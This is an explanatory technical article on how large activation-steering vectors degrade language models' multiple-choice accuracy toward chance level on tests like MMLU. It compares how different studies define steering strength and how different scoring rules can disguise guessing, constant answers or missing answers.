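# How Large Steering Vectors Push Language Models Toward Chance on Multiple-Choice Tests

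## Steering vectors and what counts as a large one

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal activations. This can make the model's text more cheerful, for example, or make the model less likely to refuse a request. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, recounts how its model Claude 3 Sonnet started talking about the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers turned up an internal direction that responded to mentions of the bridge. Because steering takes little compute and requires no retraining, safety researchers have tried it against social bias, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

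Steering also makes the model worse at tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour. The engineer multiplies the steering vector by a number, the steering coefficient, before adding it, and the model gets worse at these tasks as the coefficient grows. Researchers usually measure this decline with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, with questions in 57 subjects from international law to medical genetics. Each question has four options, A to D, and one of them is right, so random guessing scores 25% on average. This expected score is called chance level, and it equals 1/N on a test with N options per question. Under strong steering, some models score at about chance level.

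Whether a steering vector counts as strong depends on the activations it is added to, so a coefficient of 5 can leave one model unaffected and severely degrade another.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of thousands of numbers. Each layer in turn takes these vectors as input and adds to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B has 28.

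Each layer makes two additions. Its attention module brings in information from earlier token positions, and its feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the layer in a form that comes to this, with h for the residual stream:

- h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))
- next h = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

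"Norm" stands for normalisation, the step that rescales an activation to a standard size before a component reads it. The common versions are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling a vector barely changes the result. Normalisation changes only the copy that the component reads, not the residual stream itself, which tends to get longer from layer to layer because every layer adds to it.

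After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the four answer letters were the only possible tokens and had logits of 3, 1, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 76%, 10%, 10% and 4%. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

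In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) give a model an MMLU question and its four options, end the prompt with "The answer is", and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. These four probabilities are the model's answer distribution for that question. Steering can change this kind of score only by changing the four logits relative to one another.

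### How to build a steering vector

Most methods for making a steering vector contrast two sets of examples. To get a vector for "evil", Taimeskhanov and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 12B to write 500 texts that display the trait. The contrasting set was either 500 texts that display the opposite trait or 500 that the model to be steered generated from an empty prompt. They ran both sets through the model to be steered, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and averaged it over the tokens of each text to get one vector per text. The steering vector is the mean of the "evil" vectors minus the mean of the others.

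In two dimensions, if the evil texts average (6, 1) and the others average (2, 4), the difference of means is (4, −3). Its norm, or length, is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Dividing by the norm gives (0.8, −0.6), a unit vector, which has the same direction but a length of 1. Some papers inject the original difference and others inject the unit vector, which causes most of the confusion about coefficients.

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, compute a steering vector from 100 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, in which the user states a false belief, but one endorses the belief and the other corrects it. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, take the difference within each pair, average the 100 differences, and scale the result to length 1.

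Wolf and colleagues also begin with pairs, 128 for each behaviour. For harmfulness, each pair consists of a harmful instruction from a collection of attack prompts and an ordinary request from a collection of user chats. They take the first principal component of the 128 differences rather than their average. This is the unit vector v whose squared inner product with the differences is largest on average. Squaring removes the sign, so v and −v fit equally well, and the researcher has to find out which one points toward "more harmful". They repeat this for each layer, which gives one vector per layer.

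Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, which needs no contrast. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active "features" out of a large dictionary, possibly millions. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream that can be used as a steering vector. Researchers, or another model, label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. The label therefore describes when the feature is active, and may not predict what happens when its vector is added. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, and one labeled "gender bias awareness" also raised the model's age-bias score by 13%.

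However the vector was obtained, it is applied by changing h to h + c·v at the chosen layer, where c is the steering coefficient. A negative c pushes toward the opposite behaviour. If h is (10, 10), v is (4, −3) and c is 2, the next layer receives (18, 4). Later layers only add to the stream, so the extra (8, −6) stays in it through to the output, along with any changes it causes in what those layers add.

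### Why a coefficient of 5 can be mild or ruinous

The phrase "steering strength" can refer to five quantities: the coefficient c; the steering norm, which is the length of the vector c·v added to the residual stream; the ratio of that norm to the stream's normal length at the layer where the vector is added; the number of layers that get the vector; and the number of token positions that get it. The table holds the coefficient at 5 and varies the other four. Its numbers are made up but plausible.

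| Set-up, always with coefficient 5 | Length of v | Normal length of the stream | Norm added per layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit vector, one late layer | 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Unit vector, one early layer | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Unnormalised vector, one late layer | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Unit vector, twenty late layers | 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% at each layer, up to 100% in total |

The experiment in the last row makes twenty additions of length 5, which sum to a vector of length 100 if they all point the same way and to less if they don't. The description "unit vectors, coefficient 5" would, on its own, make this look like the weakest steering in the table.

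Wolf and colleagues inject unit vectors with one shared coefficient. They use 20 layers for racial bias, the 11th through the 30th from the end, and nine layers for harmfulness. At the same coefficient, the bias vectors can therefore add up to more than twice the total length of the harmfulness vectors, before counting how later layers respond. Wolf and colleagues expect the loss of helpfulness to become strong at a coefficient between 1 and 10.

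Anthropic's numbers are on a different scale from Wolf and colleagues', so a 5 in one study isn't equivalent to a 5 in the other. Anthropic's researchers varied a "steering factor" from −20 to 20, a range they call arbitrary, and found that MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features. They don't state in the post how long a vector one unit of the factor adds, and they refer to an earlier paper for implementation details.

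Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer one layer in each of eleven models, multiplying the unnormalised difference of means by up to 200. When they repeat the experiment with normalised vectors, they use multipliers up to 2,000. The largest steering vectors in the two experiments would be the same length if the unnormalised vectors had a length of about ten. At such sizes, the steering vector is much larger than the rest of the residual stream, and the model's output stops depending on the question.

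Another problem with unnormalised vectors is that their length depends on how well the contrasting examples agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares many datasets and finds that the individual differences between paired activations have similar lengths across datasets, while the averaged vectors vary widely in length because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Two differences of length 10 average to a vector of length 10 if they are parallel, about 7 if they are at right angles, and zero if they are opposed. The same coefficient therefore pushes harder for a behaviour whose examples agree than for one whose examples conflict.

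Studies also differ in which token positions they steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the vector at every position of the prompt in their main experiments, and Anthropic also steers the whole prompt, including the user's question. Sharma and colleagues add it only at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model then writes. This difference matters a lot on a multiple-choice question because the model produces its answer letter at the last position, which gets information about the question through attention to earlier positions. Steering only the last position changes the computation there but leaves the representations at earlier positions unchanged, while steering every position changes those representations too.

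### The ratio to the residual stream

Several papers from 2026 report the size of a steering vector as a ratio. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) defines this ratio as the norm of the added vector divided by the typical scale of the residual stream at that layer, so at a value of 0.1 the added vector is one tenth as long as the stream typically is. We will call this ratio the "relative norm". *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds the ratio into its method. Its code multiplies a unit vector by a chosen fraction of each token's activation length, and the sweep runs that fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both papers argue that residual streams differ too much in length for any fixed coefficient to carry over from one place to another.

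*Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation norms grow exponentially with depth in every model it examines, and at different rates even within one model family. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the growth looks closer to linear, with the norm roughly equal to the layer number. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that the norm also grows with model size, so a coefficient tuned on a small model will usually be too small for a larger one in the same family.

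The number format of a model's weights can affect how large a steering coefficient is relative to the residual. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which steers moral reasoning, measured a residual length of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model with its weights compressed to four bits, against about 50 without compression. In the compressed model, the paper's coefficients of 40 to 60 amount to relative norms of only 0.09 to 0.14. In the uncompressed model, a coefficient of about 7 would give a relative norm of 0.14.

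Dividing by a typical activation length makes sense only if activations have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) checked this on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. From the fourth layer on, the lengths clustered around their mean, with a standard deviation of at most 8.5% of the mean in the four main models and at most 14.6% in all eight tested. However, the paper measured only the last token of each text, so it doesn't directly show whether lengths also cluster at the other positions that whole-prompt steering changes.

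For a sparse-autoencoder feature that represents the Eiffel Tower, added at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best steering strength is about half the layer's typical activation length. At much lower strengths the model answers as it would without steering, and at much higher ones its text becomes strings such as "E E E E". The usable range between the two is narrow and varies with the prompt. This result comes from one feature in one model, and half the typical activation length is already large by other standards.

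*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that reads both images and text toward fear, shows why. At the three layers it uses, the residual stream has a length of roughly 244 to 391, while the average fearful and neutral activations differ by only 33 to 59. Moving from the neutral average to the fearful one therefore takes a relative norm of about 0.14. A relative norm of 1 would be about seven times as large, and the authors avoided it because they expected gibberish. If Taimeskhanov and colleagues' vectors had the same length relative to their residual streams as these do, which nobody has shown, a coefficient of 200 would add a vector nearly thirty times as long as the stream.

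### Where different models break

Sharma and colleagues offer the clearest comparison between models because they steered four models in the same way. They added a unit-length sycophancy vector at the 19th, 20th and 21st layers, using ten coefficients from −6 to 30, and had each model write answers to 1,550 questions. They then counted degenerate answers, meaning those nearly empty or stuck in repetition.

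Mistral 7B gave less than 20% degenerate answers at coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5. At −6 the share was 85 to 96%, depending on the prompt format, and from 6 upward the model was just as unusable. Llama 3.1 8B also stayed below 20% between −2.5 and 2.5. Its share hovered around 20% at 6 and was higher at −6, and at 20 it produced only degenerate text. The coefficients that first made Mistral unusable barely affected Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini never exceeded 20% at any coefficient, although their answers were clearly less accurate at 28 and 30.

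Mistral may look more fragile than Qwen partly because its residual stream is shorter, but Sharma and colleagues don't report the lengths. Llama's stream has a length of roughly 20 at layer 20. Because the same vector is added three times, a coefficient of 2.5 adds 7.5 in total, a bit over a third of the stream's length. A coefficient of 6 adds 18, nearly the whole length, and the output starts to degrade. A coefficient of 20 adds 60, three times the length, and the output breaks down completely. This progression is about what one would predict from the relative norm alone. The Qwen model in *Rule vs. Consequence* already had a length of about 50 at layer 10 without compression, so Qwen 2.5 may also have a longer stream, which would make the same addition relatively smaller. Without measurements on the same models, this remains a guess.

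Rescaling probably won't remove every difference, though. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) measured the dose at which steering through a single neuron makes text collapse into repetition. For 24 random neurons in each of six models, it divided that dose by a budget computed from the model's weights and one ordinary run. The collapse came at between 1.37 and 1.65 times the budget in five Qwen and Llama models, but at 0.31 times the budget in Google's Gemma 3. The collapse point tends to track how many dimensions the stream's length is spread over, which a plain ratio of lengths doesn't account for.

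### What the relative norm still misses

Of the five quantities, the relative norm is the best for comparing papers. It accounts for the length of the vector and the length of the residual stream, the two largest sources of misleading comparisons, and anyone with access to the model can compute it from a few ordinary runs. Papers also need to report the layers and token positions, because steering with a relative norm of 0.1 at one layer is a different experiment from doing so at twenty.

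Injection depth matters beyond its effect on the stream's length. Sharma and colleagues also varied the depth, using a new vector for each one and 60 questions per setting. In Llama at a coefficient of 6, all answers were degenerate when the injection centred on layer 16, but only 15% were when it centred on layer 20. The stream's length grows only from about 16 to about 20 between those layers, so the relative norm hardly changes. Earlier injections may do more damage because they have more layers left to disturb, though the vectors also differ.

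A steering vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length, so a ratio of lengths can't fully predict it. The clearest evidence comes from flipping the coefficient's sign, which reverses the vector without changing its length. With the injection centred on layer 18, Mistral gave 58% degenerate answers at a coefficient of 2.5 and none at −2.5. Qwen gave 58% at 28 and 2% at −28.

A steered activation may no longer resemble those the model produces in normal use, in which case papers call it "off-manifold". *Rule vs. Consequence* tests for this by checking each coordinate separately. At the strongest setting, 94.2% of coordinates stayed within three standard deviations of their usual mean. This is some evidence that the activations remained typical, but it is limited, because 99.7% would normally fall within those limits if the coordinates followed a bell curve. A vector can also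 have ordinary coordinates in a combination that no real text would produce.

A steering vector's size can also be measured by how much it changes the model's output logits, instead of at the point where it is added. Wolf and colleagues did this on MMLU questions with two versions of Llama 2 13B. For small coefficients, the change in the logits was proportional to the coefficient, and each unit of coefficient moved the full vector of logits by a distance of 40 to 60. This measure captures the combined effect of layers, positions and depth, but it is specific to the model, vectors and questions used, and it doesn't show which way the logits for the four answer letters moved.

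## Four different ways a model can score at chance

Chance level is 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, 50% on a test with two options, and 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. A random guesser is equally likely to pick the right option whichever letter it has, so chance level doesn't depend on the answer key. A single run of guesses usually scores slightly above or below chance. On 100 four-option questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points, so roughly 95% of random guessers score between 16% and 34%. On the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, the standard error is less than 0.4 points.

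A model can score 25% without guessing. If it answers C to every question, it gets about a quarter of them right. A model that can still identify most of the correct answers can also score about 25% if it often fails to write a letter. Any explanation of why steering lowers accuracy to chance has to account for how the model reached that score, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

### One test, four models

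Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the right answer is A on 22 of them, B on 26, C on 27 and D on 25.

Under uniform guessing, the model gives each letter a probability of 25% on every question. The four letter logits are equal, so steering must have removed any differences the question used to produce between them. The mean probability of the right answer is exactly 25%, with no sampling error, because it is 25% on every question.

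A model can also put nearly all its probability on one letter that varies from question to question and is unrelated to the right answer. We call this confident guessing. The expected score is still 25%, but each question contributes almost 0 or almost 1, so the standard error is 4.3 points. The logits are far apart, and steering may even have made the model more certain than before. The theory of Wolf and colleagues predicts this outcome for very large steering vectors, although they describe the model in that limit as "uniformly random".

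A confident guesser has an expected score of exactly 25% only if it picks the four letters equally often. On this test, A is the least common right answer, correct on 22% of the questions. A model that picks A on a random 70% of the questions and each other letter on 10% therefore has an expected score of 0.7 × 22% + 0.1 × 78%, or 23.2%.

At the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every question, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts for a large enough steering vector. Always answering C scores 27% on this test, and always answering A scores 22%. When one option is correct much more often than the others, always choosing it can look like real ability. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed a small Qwen model until each weight in its main layers had one of only three values. On three two-option tests of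 grammar, paraphrase and reading, the compressed model gave the same answer throughout and scored between 62.7% and 69.7%.

In the last case, some of the model's outputs are unusable. If 60 of its 100 outputs contain no letter and the other 40 are guesses, about 10 answers are right and the score is about 10%. But if the model gets 25 of those 40 right, an accuracy of 62.5% when it answers, the score is 25%. A competent model with a formatting problem can therefore get the same score as a model that guesses on every question.

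*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score that could have come from missing answer tags alone. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 14 styles while it reasoned through 171 MMLU questions, and marked a response wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag. Steering toward an "educational" style cut accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, and a second model rated the coherence of the steered text at 1.7 out of 5. If the steered model was as accurate as usual whenever it produced a tag, accuracy would fall to 24.7% if about 63% of responses lacked one. The model was probably less accurate than usual, given how incoherent its text was, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

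### What each scoring rule makes of them

Researchers score multiple-choice answers in at least four ways. They can divide the probability of the right letter by the combined probability of the four letters, as Wolf and colleagues do in their main experiments. They can use the right letter's probability over the model's whole vocabulary, without rescaling. They can count a question as correct if the right letter is the most probable of the four. Or they can let the model write an answer and read the letter from the text.

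The table shows the results of applying these rules to the 100 questions, with "±" for one standard error. In the last row, the model gives almost all the probability on 60 of the questions to tokens other than the four letters, and spreads the small remainder evenly over A to D.

| Model | Share among A to D | Whole vocabulary | Top choice among A to D | One sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
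| Uniform guessing | 25% | 25% | 22% if ties go to A | 25 ± 4.3% |
| Confident guessing | 25 ± 4.3% | 25 ± 4.3% | 25 ± 4.3% | 25 ± 4.3% |
| Always C | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| No letter on 60, uniform guessing on 40 | 25% | 10% | 22% if ties go to A | 10 ± 2.7% |

The 22% in the first row is an artefact of the top-choice rule. Real logits almost never tie exactly, but if A's logit is slightly higher than the other letters' on every question, the model is scored as always answering A, even though its probabilities are nearly uniform.

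The top-choice rule can also miss a large loss of confidence. Suppose the model gives the right letter 28% and each wrong letter 24% on every question. The mean probability of the right answer is then 28%, close to the 25% expected by chance, but top-choice accuracy is 100%. On a steering plot, the probability curve can therefore fall almost to chance while the top-choice curve hardly moves.

Rescaling to the four letters hides unusable output, as the last row shows. It can also reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's written answers. If the four letters together hold only 1% of the probability, but the right letter holds 70% of that 1%, the model scores 70% after rescaling and 0.7% over the whole vocabulary. It would almost never write the right letter.

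Studies that read answers from text also have to decide how to handle outputs that contain no answer. Sprejer and colleagues count them as wrong. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steer small Gemma and Qwen models on two-option questions. They record outputs with no answer as failed generations and omit any setting with fewer than 20 readable answers. In the example, dropping the 60 outputs without a letter raises the score from 10% to 25% (10 out of 40).

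Malik and colleagues use another rule, which ignores the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option, adjusted for length. This avoids trouble with letters, but it can by itself bring an undamaged model close to chance. Their uncompressed Qwen model scored 44.7% on MMLU by letter and only 27.0% by option text.

Anthropic estimated Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from ten sampled answers per question. Its researchers call this noisy, and say that log probabilities for the options would have been more precise but would have taken significant engineering effort. On 100 questions, taking ten samples per question instead of one reduces the standard error from 4.3 to about 1.4 points for a uniform guesser, but hardly reduces it for a confident guesser, which gives the same letter all ten times.

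### Measurements that tell them apart

The entropy of the answer distribution separates uniform guessing from confident guessing. For one question, it is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each letter's probability after rescaling the four to add up to 1. Entropy is 2 bits when all four letters have 25% and 0 when one letter has 100%. Probabilities of 76%, 10%, 10% and 4% give about 1.2 bits.

Researchers have to calculate the entropy for each question and then take the average. If they average the distributions first, a confident guesser whose choices are spread evenly across the letters gets 25% for each letter and an entropy of 2 bits, the same as a uniform guesser, even though its entropy on each question is almost zero. Researchers who can't see the probabilities can sample repeated answers to each question instead. Two answers to the same question agree about 25% of the time under uniform guessing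 and nearly always under confident guessing.

A confident guesser and a model that always answers C both have low entropy, but a histogram of the chosen letters distinguishes them. Malik and colleagues made one after their compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU. The model had answered A on 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, so its score was essentially the share of questions whose right answer is A. The score alone was too low for uniform guessing, at more than five standard errors below 25%.

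They then trained the compressed model further on example answers. It now chose A 6,801 times, B 2,505 times, C 1,248 times and D 3,488 times, and its accuracy was 24.3%. The scores before and after this training differ by little more than a point, but the model had gone from choosing the same letter almost every time to something much more like guessing with a lean toward A.

To avoid mistaking a constant answer for ability, Malik and colleagues also calculate balanced accuracy. They measure accuracy separately on the questions whose right answer is A, B, C or D, then average the four results. A model that always answers C gets 100% on the C questions and 0% on the others, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 25%, which is chance. They credit a model with ability only if its balanced accuracy beats chance by two standard errors and its ordinary accuracy beats both chance and the best constant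 answer by the same margin. On the 100-question test, a model would need an ordinary accuracy of about 36% to pass.

Unusable output lowers the total probability of the four letters or, when the model writes out its responses, the share that contain a valid answer. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) plots that share against steering strength. In every category of question, more than 88% of responses were valid at strengths up to 2.0, but fewer than 68% were valid at 4.0. An accuracy curve that continued to 4.0 would have reflected both changed answers and missing ones.

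Shuffling the options tests whether the model is choosing an option for its content or for its letter. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that with four options each one appears once as A, once as B, once as C and once as D. They calculate two numbers from the results:

- The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option, identified by its text, changes between rotations.
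- The positional skew is the standard deviation of the four letters' shares among the answers to those questions.

The product of the two equals the standard deviation of the letters' shares among all answers. When the model sticks to one option on a question, that question adds one answer to each letter, so only questions where the model's choice flips can make the shares uneven.

A model that always answers C has a flip rate of 100% and a skew of 0.43, the largest skew possible with four options. Both measures can be computed without an answer key. If a model guesses confidently, it may pick one option per question, usually a wrong one, and keep picking it when the options are reordered. Its flip rate is then zero, and it is still responding to what the options say. If it instead guesses again for each order, it picks the same option all four times on only one question in 64, so its flip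 rate is about 98% and its skew is close to zero. In that case, reordering the options is enough to change its choice.

Averaging over the rotations also removes the effect of an uneven answer key. A model that always answers C gets each question right in exactly one of the four rotations, so it scores 25% even if C is the correct answer to 27% of the questions in their original order.

None of these measurements shows whether the model has lost the information needed for the right answer or has it and fails to use it. Malik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right letter from the model's final-layer activations. It was right 43.8% of the time for the uncompressed model and 26.7% for the compressed model that nearly always answered A, so such a classifier could recover almost nothing from the compressed model. The same may not hold for a steered model, because compression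 changes the weights and steering doesn't.

### Which letters unsteered models prefer

Undamaged models have letter preferences too, and a steered model might fall back on them when it can no longer use the question. *SCOPE* (2025) measured eight model versions on four-option questions and found that the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer to each of the four positions in turn and found that some models avoid D. Because D was always the last option, the experiment doesn't show whether these models avoid the letter or the position.

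Ok and colleagues provide the broadest measurements, covering 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. On the tests with more than two options, moving every right answer from a model's worst letter to its best one raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 points. In one of their examples, Phi-3 Mini answers A whatever the order of the options. The question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the right option is "heat". The model is right when "heat" is in place A. In the other three orders it still chooses A, with 56% to 68% of the probability, but "heat" gets the remaining 32% to 44%. The model can evidently still distinguish the right answer, but its bias toward A is slightly stronger.

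This suggests how a mild preference could determine a model's answers under steering. Suppose a model's preference for A adds 0.5 to that letter's logit. If the right letter would otherwise lead A by 3, the preference changes nothing, but if steering shrinks that lead to 0.2, the model answers A. Ok and colleagues' results on unsteered models are consistent with this. When they compared a question that flipped with one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time. Less accurate models also flipped more, with a rank correlation of −0.95. They point out that these are correlations.

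Malik and colleagues' letter counts show that a broken model doesn't necessarily fall back on its old preference. Their uncompressed model chose D for 8,303 of its 14,042 answers and A for only 301. After compression, it almost always chose A, which had been its least popular letter. Compression and steering damage a model in different ways, so this result doesn't predict which letter a steered model would choose. But it does mean researchers have to count the letters at each steering coefficient, because they can't infer them from the unsteered model.

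The steering vector can also favour one answer letter. Some researchers build vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A stands for one behaviour and B for the other. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that such vectors often work better when the desired answer has a particular letter, and that the favoured letter differs between datasets. If part of a vector pushes the model toward answering B, a large coefficient amplifies that part too, and that alone could make the model answer B every time. Wolf and colleagues built their vectors from instructions and statements without lettered options, so this cause is unlikely in their experiments.

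### What steering studies have published

No steering study appears to have published letter counts or per-question entropies for MMLU at increasing coefficients. Those numbers would show which of the four failures produces the 25% score.

The closest evidence comes from BBQ, a test of social bias whose three options are two groups of people and some version of "unknown". In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) steered models away from stereotypes and counted how often the answers moved to "unknown". On 1,500 questions whose text states the answer, 20.8% of the answers moved to "unknown", and all of those were wrong. On questions whose text leaves the answer open, 23.1% moved there, and all of those were right. The same shift lowered accuracy on half of the test and raised it on the other half. The shift also depended on the model, as steering barely changed the share of "unknown"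 answers from Llama 3.2 3B in five of the six categories tested. MMLU has no regular "unknown" option, so a model with this tendency would have to express it in some other way, perhaps by writing no letter.

As a control, Cox and colleagues steered in random directions orthogonal to their steering vector. As the coefficient grew, the share of answers that changed levelled off near 50%, which they interpreted as the model approaching random guessing between two options. However, they had randomised which option was A, so a model that always answered A would also change about half of its answers. The plateau is good evidence that the answers no longer depended on the question, but it doesn't show whether the model was guessing randomly or always choosing the same letter.

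A score clearly below chance rules out uniform guessing. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B toward compassion, and at high coefficients its MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to below 25%. This could happen if the model favored a letter that is rarely correct, or if it often gave no answer. There is some reason to suspect missing answers, because on emotional prompts the same kind of steering lengthened the model's responses from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024. If the model also writes at length on MMLU, it may run out of tokens before it answers.

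Wolf and colleagues provide indirect evidence about unusable output by comparing two ways of scoring Llama 2 13B. They used the probabilities of the four answer letters and also sampled full responses, and they report similar results. If most responses had contained no answer and had been counted as wrong, the sampled scores should have been much lower, but they don't make clear how they treated such responses. Each point on their main curves is an average over 100 questions, so a histogram of the 100 probabilities behind a single point near 25% would help identify uniform guessing. Uniform guessing would put all of them at 25%, while confident guessing and a constant answer would each put about 75 near zero and 25 near one.

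## Accuracy measured at increasing steering strength

Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy over a wide range of steering strengths. Accuracy fell in all three studies as steering strength increased, but only Wolf and colleagues report that it settled at 25%. At practical strengths, accuracy usually falls by a few percentage points.

Showing that accuracy falls to chance (25% with four answer options) is harder than showing that it falls at all. The model has to start well above chance, the steering has to be strong enough for the accuracy curve to flatten out, and the test needs enough questions to distinguish 25% accuracy from 30%.

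### Whether accuracy settles at 25%

Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic sweep in 2024, on four older models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and the chat version of each. The chat versions are trained to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers steered them toward harmfulness and racism, and the original versions away from both. For the racism vectors, the prompts in each pair contain the same biased statement, endorsed in one and called false and racist in the other.

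They then tested the steered models on 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects: international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. For each subject, they plotted the average probability of the right letter at each coefficient. The nine curves in their main plots cover Llama 2 13B with both kinds of vector and its chat version with the racism vector. These curves show the right letter's share of the total probability on A to D. Wolf and colleagues write that the average converges to one quarter and cite these plots as evidence, but they don't list the values at the largest coefficients.

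For Llama 3.1 8B they published only curves scored over the whole vocabulary, and their statement about one quarter doesn't extend to these.

Each curve rests on 100 questions, so its standard error can be as large as 4.3 points. If a steered model could still answer one question in ten and chose at random on the rest, its expected score would be 10% + 90% × 25%, or 32.5%, which could easily be mistaken for chance on 100 questions. Pooling the three subjects reduces the standard error to √(0.25 × 0.75 / 300), or 2.5 points, which puts this model three standard errors above chance. Every coefficient is tested on the same questions, so a curve can look smooth and still be several points too high or too low throughout.

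Because Wolf and colleagues average probabilities, the error would be zero under uniform guessing and close to 4.3 points under confident guessing. Probabilities with a standard deviation of 10 points would fall in between, with an error of 1 point. Readers could therefore use error bars at the flat end of the curve to distinguish the two kinds of guessing. Wolf and colleagues plot error bars but say only that they used "mean squared error", so it's unclear whether the bars measure the spread between questions.

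Comparing the three subjects offers another check, because each has its own answer key. With 100 questions, the share whose right answer is C typically differs from 25% by about 4 points, so a model that always answered C would score differently on each subject. Curves that flattened out at 21%, 26% and 30% would rule out uniform guessing, even though they would look on a plot as if they converged to 25%.

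Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) steered toward "evil" and plotted MMLU accuracy against the steering coefficient. They conclude that stronger steering inevitably lowers accuracy, but they don't claim that accuracy falls to 25%, which they give as the score for random guessing.

Accuracy could also fall below 25%. The test used DeepEval, an open-source library that by default counts an answer as right only if the output exactly matches the correct letter. At a coefficient of 200, the most probable next tokens for models steered toward "evil" include "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous". A model that answers every question with "destruction" scores 0% under exact matching. The same model would score about 25% under Wolf and colleagues' main rule, which compares only the probabilities of A to D, because its preference among the four letters would no longer depend on the question.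 Whether very strong steering lowers accuracy to 25% or to zero can therefore depend on the scoring rule alone.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured how well steered models predict a million tokens of ordinary web text. The prediction error grew with the steering coefficient, then flattened at large values. This supports the idea that performance eventually stops getting worse, but we can't tell from prediction error what level multiple-choice accuracy settles at.

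The experiments by Herbster and colleagues and by Sprejer and colleagues, described earlier, did produce scores at or below chance, but missing answers may explain part of the drop in each.

### How sharply accuracy falls

Anthropic's October 2024 sweep of Claude 3 Sonnet covers many more directions than the other two. MMLU accuracy dropped steeply when the steering factor was outside the range −5 to 5. Anthropic's researchers write that strong steering sometimes made the model unusable, but they give no accuracy figures for the extremes and don't claim that accuracy reached chance.

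The researchers were surprised that all 29 features shared the same usable range. However, they tested only nine steering factors from −20 to 20, so they could locate the edge of that range only roughly. If one feature began to lower accuracy at 6 and another at 9, a test this coarse could make their limits look the same.

The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of what the model wrote when steered too strongly. The model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steered with the feature for gender bias awareness. Without steering, it offered several completions, some with "she" and some with "he". At a factor of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and added a comment about nursing as a historically female profession. At a factor of 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about men in elementary school teaching.

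The text at 12 is still mostly grammatical, but the model is no longer doing the task. If it treated an MMLU question the same way, it would write about gender instead of choosing a letter. Anthropic estimated accuracy from sampled answers, so such failures could push the measured accuracy below 25%, depending on how the researchers scored answers without a letter.

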